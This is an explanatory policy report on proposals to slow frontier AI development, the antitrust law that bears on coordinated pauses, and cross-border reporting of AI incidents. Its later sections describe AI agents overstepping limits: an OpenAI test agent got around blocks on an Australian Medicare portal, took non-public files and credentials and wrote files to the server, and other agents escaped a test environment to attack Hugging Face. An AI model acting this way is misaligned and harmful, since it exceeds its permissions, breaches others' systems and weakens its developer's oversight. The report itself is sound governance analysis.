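On 12 September 2026, between the summer talks and the accord, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The law firm Holland & Knight described his plan and analyzed its legal problems.

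Amodei's first step is to place independent evaluators inside each frontier developer, with nearly the same access as employees. They would check safety practices, report incidents and assess how models behave. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, later agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Unlike bank supervisors, who do not work for the banks, an evaluator with a contract that large has a reason not to upset its client.

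In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. They might set capability checkpoints, so that a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could train it further or release it. They might also restrict how much computing power is used in training, how training runs are structured, or how AI is used to improve AI.

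The third step extends coordination to China and other countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, which Amodei modelled on the American-Soviet missile limits. The newspaper objected that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

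Only the second and third steps require competitors to agree with one another. Amodei wrote that regulating every American frontier developer would be most effective, because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate. He is interested in voluntary coordination largely because no such law exists.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. The ban also applies only to agreements between separate parties, so a company that decides by itself to delay releasing a model does not break Section 1.

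Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", including price fixing, bid rigging, market division and plain restrictions on output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court does not ask whether it actually did harm or whether the companies had a good reason for it.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

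The choice between these methods often decides the case. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and any member of a conspiracy may have to pay for the harm done by all. If four developers caused $1 billion in losses, each could be liable for the full $3 billion. The Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years. Because the penalties are so severe, a general counsel may advise against a meeting even if they think an illegal agreement is unlikely.

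### Why a slowdown may count as a restriction on output

Suppose four developers each release a better model every four months, then agree to release one every eight months instead. Their customers pay the same subscription for half as many improvements, and none of the four offers a faster alternative. The agreement is arguably a restriction on output because the developers supply less of what they compete on, even though their software can still be copied without limit.

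The US government has challenged an agreement to slow technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents and to install new devices only on dates they all accepted. They settled the case without a trial, so it is not a binding precedent. The comparison is still awkward for AI developers, because the carmakers' cooperation on a safety problem delayed the solution.

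The wording and structure of an AI agreement would affect how a court saw it. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to jointly slow capabilities with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research creates something the companies could not easily produce alone, while the slowdown by itself only removes competition.

A court would not necessarily treat an agreement to pause AI development temporarily in response to a dangerous capability as automatically illegal. Judges usually keep that treatment for conduct they know well, and they have never tried a case about such a pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down the NCAA's limit on televised college football games, but only after applying the rule of reason. It used that test even though the limit reduced output, because a sports league cannot exist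 without some agreement among its members.

Developers would also have trouble under the rule of reason, because they want to claim safety as the benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Twelve years later, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, the Court held that lawyers for poor defendants had broken the law by jointly refusing cases until their fees rose, even though their cause was good.

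The developers' best argument is probably that shared safety rules benefit the market by making customers more willing to buy AI. This argument suits a shared test for reliability quite well, but it suits a pause to prevent a pandemic much less well, because most of the people protected would not be customers of any of the companies.

### Four ways to coordinate a pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), written by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain, describes how such a pause could work. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed these tests, its developer would stop certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would all then study the danger and add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

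Alaga and Schuett described four versions of this scheme. The table lists the likely antitrust risk of each under American law as of early December 2026.

| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Their own policies and public pressure | Low if each decides alone; higher if they signal plans to one another |
| Contract | They have promised each other to pause | High, because the contract proves the agreement |
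| Shared auditor | They have agreed to follow the same auditor's decisions | Moderate to high, depending on the auditor's powers |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders it | Very low |

Voluntary pausing fits competition law best, since companies can respond to the same danger in the same way without agreeing to. The legal risk lies in how a company notifies its competitors. It can publish its findings and announce that it has stopped work, but if it privately asks rivals whether they will stop too and waits for their answers before deciding, a court could find an agreement. However, a company might not pause without assurance that its rivals will too.

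A contract would assure each company that the others had committed to the same limits, but it would also give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement between competitors. Narrow terms could reduce the legal risk. A four-week halt to one dangerous type of training, with a fixed end date, would be much easier to defend than a general limit on progress. Even then, the companies could not rely on the courts to enforce the contract, because a judge would refuse if it were found to be illegal.

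Developers that share an auditor don't need to exchange confidential results directly. Competition lawyers would still look for a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which rivals coordinate through a third party. The risk is fairly low if the auditor applies published criteria to each model and reports only to its developer. It rises sharply if all the companies must stop when one fails a test, because they have then agreed in advance to limit their own work. SAFA's planners will have to decide how much power to give their auditors.

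A legal requirement removes nearly all of this risk, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. They may also lobby for the law together, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the petitioners want to limit competition. But Alaga and Schuett's scheme is meant to respond to a newly discovered capability, so a legislature would have to give a regulator the power to order pauses well before anyone discovered it.

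### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei recognised that the second step of his plan was legally difficult. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before beginning.

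The two men may have been discussing different things, although reports presented their statements as a disagreement. Altman was referring to work that would give the public confidence in frontier AI, and much of that work is already lawful. He did not argue that rivals could freely agree on release dates. Amodei wanted companies to be able to discuss pace, which carries the greatest legal risk.

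American competition officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for established companies to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. A legal analysis on Mondaq collected these views.

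Others distrusted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A company in the lead has something to gain from a pause even if its fears are sincere. The American Conservative, like Cohere's Aidan Gomez, worried about barriers to new companies.

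Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported legislation so that doubts about the law would not discourage legitimate cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that companies would lose their excuse for staying silent if they could share information about threats without legal risk.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted independent antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Another thought the agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety at all, because the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it and because doing so could let officials excuse other restraints on competition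 for whatever social aim was fashionable.

The officials' position is convincing for warnings about jailbreaks, stolen models and attacks. It offers less reassurance to companies considering a joint slowdown, because Woodward can promise that his division will not sue, but he cannot stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX) of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

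Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explained that the plaintiffs relied on public statements and press reports and had no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In their account, Amodei's essay was an offer, his rivals' replies were an acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of work was a confirmation. They treated Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally doubtful, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

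The plaintiffs argued that competitors are not allowed to decide for themselves "that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. They did not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements controlled its safety.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among eight film distributors that had gone along with a cinema operator's demands. The operator had sent the demands in a letter that named all eight, and the Court reasoned that each distributor had known the plan depended on the others. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court required plaintiffs to do more than describe similar behaviour that companies might have chosen independently.

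The developers have a reasonable answer under *Twombly*. Praising an essay is not the same as promising to delay a product, and Amodei had asked for government involvement before coordination on pace. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down, since it paused some training after the July incident and before the essay appeared. The plaintiffs would also have to put a price on how much better their subscriptions would have been without an agreement, which is very hard to do.

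SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge had refused to separate the company from the suit. The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

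The case may change behaviour long before a verdict. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The law allows a company to do this on its own, but the plaintiffs could present the delay as part of an agreement between Anthropic and its competitors. Lawyers will probably advise developers to explain such decisions by their own test results and to say less about what they hope competitors will do, which would make public discussion of pacing less candid.

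### Guidance and existing protections

Companies used to have more official advice on collaborating with competitors. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines that included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would not normally object to. One covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

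The old guidelines would not have protected a general slowdown. An agreement among most frontier developers might have left fewer than three comparable rivals outside it, and the safety zones never covered agreements that were automatically illegal. But the guidelines explained how the agencies would assess joint research or information exchange, which many safety projects involve.

Woodward has pointed to a different model, the policy statement on cybersecurity that the two agencies issued in 2014. They advised that companies could share technical information about threats, such as malware signatures, with little antitrust risk. The statement did not cover discussions of prices, costs, output or business plans. A version for AI could list jailbreaks, methods of model theft and results from tests for biological risks as suitable subjects. Release dates and training budgets would be much harder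 to include, because they are business plans, which the 2014 statement left out.

Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe a specific plan, and the department replies by saying whether it currently intends to challenge it. These letters do not bind courts or private plaintiffs, though a judge may find one persuasive. The 2014 statement drew on one such letter from 2000, about electricity companies sharing information on cyber threats. The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September, but neither agency appeared to have issued any for AI by early December 2026.

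The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some collaborations stronger protection. Courts must judge registered joint research projects under the rule of reason, which weighs their actual effects on competition, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The act would help developers set up a shared safety laboratory. It would not cover an agreement to slow AI development, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the joint project.

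Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by letting the president start a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defence. Companies that follow its terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary and that no less restrictive method would work. President Trump has used the power for munitions and nuclear energy in his second term, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. Section 708 is probably the quickest lawful way to coordinate a pause in AI development without new legislation, but using it depends on Trump, who has called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

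### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a new exemption on 23 July 2026. The announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), focused on Chinese espionage and on "distillation", in which one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a specialist at the conservative Heritage Foundation supported the bill.

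The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers espionage, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of these harms. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about these risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, including much of what Amodei proposed in his second step.

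Companies planning a joint delay would first have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A company that agreed to a pause partly to let its sales team catch up would lose the protection. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement, for instance by showing that it was likely to increase the overall risk.

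Banks's office said that the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing, boycotts and the division of markets. In the bill's text, those prohibitions limit only the exemption for sharing information. The exemption for agreed delays instead requires an exclusive security purpose, which would probably rule out the same conduct but leaves more room for dispute in court. The bill would also keep the notices from the public. Secrecy makes sense for a newly found weapon risk, but customers and smaller competitors might not learn that the largest developers had agreed to hold back a product.

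Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar exemption in June. His version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required notice to both the FTC and the attorney general and let either seek a court order. The Senate bill gives the FTC neither role, so the agency whose chairman has been most openly suspicious of an exemption would have less influence over how companies used it.

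Supporters tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow version. Riley reported in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill. The two chambers had apparently not agreed on a final version by early December.

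The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. Schiff, in the majority, could reintroduce the exemption, but many of his colleagues have promised to investigate AI companies, which does not favor a new legal protection.

The companies could lose some protection in the meantime, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. The act exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law. The House defence bill would keep it in force until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the act lapsed, developers could still rely on the 2014 statement when they warned each other about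 an attack, but the statement would protect them much less in court.

### European law and the limits of an American exemption

An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and it lists limits on "technical development" as an example. It applies to foreign companies when their agreement has substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. An agreed slowdown by developers that sell to millions of Europeans would almost certainly have such effects.

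In 2021 the European Commission punished an agreement of this type. It found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to compete at cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler, which had reported the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers could make the same distinction between agreeing on a common format for safety tests and agreeing to limit what they build.

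European law is somewhat more open than American law to a defence based on wider benefits. An agreement is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions and prove it if challenged, and they risk fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover if they are wrong. Necessity would be the hardest condition to prove, because a regulator could reply that each company was free to wait alone. The developers' July statement about competitive pressure would help them, since it explains why none of them wanted to be the first to wait.

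American permission would carry little weight in that argument. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London insurers told the US Supreme Court that British law allowed their conduct. The Court applied American law anyway, because British law had not required that conduct. European authorities would probably reason the same way about a US exemption, which would permit a pause but not order one. The written notice to the Justice Department could even hurt the companies, because the Commission can demand documents from them and the notice would describe the agreement in detail.

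The same problem would arise elsewhere. Britain has kept a ban much like Article 101 since it left the EU, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law specifically forbids competitors to restrict the development of new technology. Developers could ask each authority for advice before acting, and the European Commission gives informal guidance on new questions. Governments could also write the same limit into their own laws, so that companies wouldn't need to agree on it with each other. Until then, a developer that wants to slow down without legal risk in any of these markets has to decide alone.

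## How warnings about AI incidents cross borders

Competition law leaves developers fairly free to warn each other about attacks. Warning another country is harder, because few rules specify who must send the warning, how soon and to whom. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a health-statistics website run by the Australian government, and the prime minister's office learned of it exactly three months later. On 23 November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, so readers can follow this warning almost hour by hour.

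### The steps in a warning

A warning about an AI incident goes through seven steps, and responsibility changes hands along the way.

| Step | Who acts | What can fail | Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer or the owner of the affected system | Neither is looking | Both missed the intrusion in June |
| Classification | The developer, then the recipient | They judge only by the harm done so far | Officials rated it "low" impact |
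| Decision to disclose | The developer's managers and lawyers | They wait for certainty or stay silent | OpenAI waited about four weeks |
| Choice of recipient | The developer | The message reaches someone with no authority to act | OpenAI wrote to a public inbox |
| Verification | The recipient's technical staff | They cannot see the developer's records | Confirmation took five days |
| Response | The system's owner and security agencies | They act late, or leave out people who need to know | The AI Safety Institute heard after nine days |
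| Follow-up | Both sides | Corrections do not reach everyone who read the first version | OpenAI later changed an important detail |

### Eighty-three days before the email

The intrusion took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on the released documents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which was the date in California at the time.

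OpenAI was training and testing a model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got around the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, where it opened non-public files and wrote some of its own to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

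Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not detect the intrusion, and that Albanese asked investigators to find out why. OpenAI found it only because other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which led the company to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Without the July attack, Australia might never have heard about the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

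OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short preliminary notice and the details later. It also had contacts at a much higher level. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

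### From a public inbox to the prime minister

At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company had used AI to help write the message, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox.

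Staff began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. At 5.26 p.m. that day they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and at 6 p.m. they took the portal offline. The Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on Wednesday. On Thursday it helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco, but the call was set for five days later.

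Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, held a formal meeting with the agency on Friday 18 September. The next day, her office told the prime minister's office, and one of her staff asked whether anyone had contacted the Australian AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that nobody had, because the incident had to be handled first as a cyber matter, and offered to contact the institute the following week. His priority made sense for closing the gap in the portal, but cyber staff do not normally investigate why a model kept going after a refusal or whether its developer's other models would do the same, which are questions for the institute.

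Officials had rated the incident as low in impact, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September added that it had no regulatory implications. Six days later, the Australian public learned that Albanese had conveyed "extreme concern" to Altman. The facts had hardly changed, but technical staff had measured the damage to the data, which was small, while ministers were reacting to an AI agent that had broken into a government system and a company that had been slow to admit it. A notification rule based only on damage to data would not cover incidents like this one.

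According to the documents, government staff read on 18 September that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas and planned to publish more, within six business days if they were ready and 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual consent. Officials had good reason to want the portal secured before publication, but it was already offline, and the recipient of a warning can have its own reasons for keeping it quiet.

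### What the first warning got wrong

OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had obtained credentials, such as passwords or keys. The ministerial briefing of 18 September repeated this. Ten days later OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its account, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among what the model had retrieved from Services Australia. The difference matters because an agency needs to replace stolen credentials immediately, before anyone else can use them.

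The government also gave an early reassurance that later looked too strong. Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian bodies appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later reported that one of those bodies had blocked attempts to bypass its access controls, and that it was unclear whether a second had meant to expose the information the agents retrieved. Neither case was as serious as the Medicare intrusion. Early warnings will often contain mistakes like this, but waiting until every fact is certain would be worse, so the sender needs to mark which statements are provisional and send corrections to everyone who received the original.

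The portal went offline 88 days after the intrusion. OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days without telling Australia, and Services Australia had the warning for the last five. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 26 days, and better monitoring during training could have shortened it by far more. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

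### The Hugging Face attack

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and got into systems that Hugging Face used to run its service. The Straits Times reported that there were 700 agents. ITPro and Information Age referred only to "agents" or to an attack by OpenAI, and Information Age added that the attack also affected numerous other platforms. These accounts are compatible if 700 is the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face. The figure is not a count of victims or separate incidents.

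Any system for comparing incidents will need agreed measures of severity. The number of agents is a poor measure because a developer can start and stop hundreds of copies of an agent within minutes. A government deciding how to respond would find it more useful to know how many organisations were affected, what the agents could do inside each system and how long they went unnoticed.

OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack in the month it happened but did not report the Australian one until September. Choosing whom to warn was also simpler with Hugging Face, an AI company that can judge an agent's behaviour. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Gallagher has since asked officials to move its data elsewhere. Every country has many public agencies with old systems and no AI specialists, and these are the recipients most likely to struggle with a warning.

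### The Rapid Review and mandatory notification

The Australian government ordered a Rapid Review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, covered reporting duties and thresholds, information flow between agencies, AI companies' obligations, the adequacy of the law and the protection of government networks. They also linked the review to Australia's work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents.

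On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not publish the findings. Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but outsiders cannot read what the reviewers concluded about it, or about the five days Services Australia took to confirm the warning. The case for publishing the findings about those five days is particularly strong because Services Australia helped carry out the review.

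Three of the recommendations directly concern warnings. Under Recommendation 3, the government would "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents. Under Recommendation 4, it would explore protections for companies that report incidents or near misses, similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use information from a voluntary report against the company that supplied it. Under Recommendation 8, officials would look at criminal penalties, including a possible offence of failing to prevent one's own model from causing harm.

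To improve readiness, the review also proposed AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems that anyone can reach from the internet. It asked the AI Safety Institute to consider what capacity it needs for research and testing. Agencies in charge of national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

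The recommendations therefore did not create a duty to report, although some news accounts suggested they did. The government went further the same day, announcing that it would legislate to make frontier companies notify it rapidly of incidents. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* described this as a duty to report immediately. The bill is due in 2027. Albanese said national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify the government, which would stop companies from using a public inbox.

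Piper Alderman noted that the government had yet to define an incident, set a deadline or decide whether those who report incidents would get limited use protections. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed law. If it would not, the definition of an incident would be too narrow, because the intrusion gave an early sign of what agents can do even though it caused little harm.

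OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The parliamentary committee went further in its early advice of 12 October and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. That would help with the two longest delays in the Medicare case, because someone other than the company would look for incidents and could decide to report them.

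Europe has more precise deadlines. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, developers promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. But these reports go to European authorities, so they don't help Australia unless those authorities pass the information on. A company with users worldwide could also soon face dozens of different forms and deadlines during the same emergency.

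### The US-China channel from Beijing to Shenzhen

OpenAI warned an Australian agency directly. The United States and China are trying to build a channel between their governments for incidents where a company's email might not be enough.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. Bessent's proposal of 20 September covered AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges at that day's meeting as candid and constructive but did not go into detail about AI. At a summit in Washington a few days later, the two presidents agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange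 by November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, but their understanding there on military operations covers the two countries' own use of AI and provides no contact point for warnings. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working or published rules for it.

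Both presidents have publicly supported the channel, but almost no details of it are public. Bessent's "national security" wording in September was narrower than his reference to "serious incidents" in November, and the joint commitment says only "AI incidents". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Neither government has publicly explained who will staff the channel or how they will respond to an alert, gaps that EconoTimes noted in mid-November. The closest either has come to a deadline is the word "rapid", and neither has given companies a role. The governments may have settled these details privately, but a company that has not seen the procedure cannot follow it when it discovers an incident.

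The most serious of these gaps is the lack of a role for companies. If the agent in June had entered a Chinese health portal instead, the US government could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had reported the incident to it, and American officials were still considering in October whether the law should require such reports. Governments can only pass on warnings they receive, so a channel between them needs a domestic reporting rule in both countries.

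### What nuclear and health notification can offer

Governments have already solved parts of this problem for nuclear accidents. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials told other countries nothing for two days, and acknowledged the accident only after radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Within five months, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it.

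Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident has released, or may release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. The state gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then sends updates on the cause, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective steps. It can notify the affected countries directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country names a contact point that must be available at all hours, and the IAEA runs exercises to check that the system works. States may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

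The International Health Regulations, which countries revised in 2005 after China had concealed the early spread of SARS, have a better way of deciding what to report. Officials assess whether an event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If it meets at least two of these criteria, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

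This method would suit AI because two positive answers are enough to require a report, even if nobody has yet been seriously harmed. An AI version might ask whether the harm was serious, whether the behaviour was unexpected, whether the agent reached a system in another country, and whether the victim could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. For the Medicare intrusion, the answer to the first question would be no, but the answers to the second and third would be yes, so OpenAI would have had to report it despite its "low" impact.

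The WHO also has the right to ask a country to verify a news story or a doctor's message, without waiting for its government to come forward. The country should send a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and it asked for more information the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, which was late.

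| Feature | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could affect safety abroad | Two of four questions, or a listed disease | The questions transfer well |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | A first notice within 24 hours is realistic if updates can follow |
| Contacts | Named authorities, reachable at all hours | Named national offices, reachable at all hours | Transfers easily and costs little |
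| Outside evidence | Radiation monitors in other countries | Unofficial reports that the WHO can follow up | Victims and researchers could report; nothing matches a radiation monitor |
| Source of the facts | Licensed plants that report to a national regulator | Doctors and laboratories | Needs a duty on developers |

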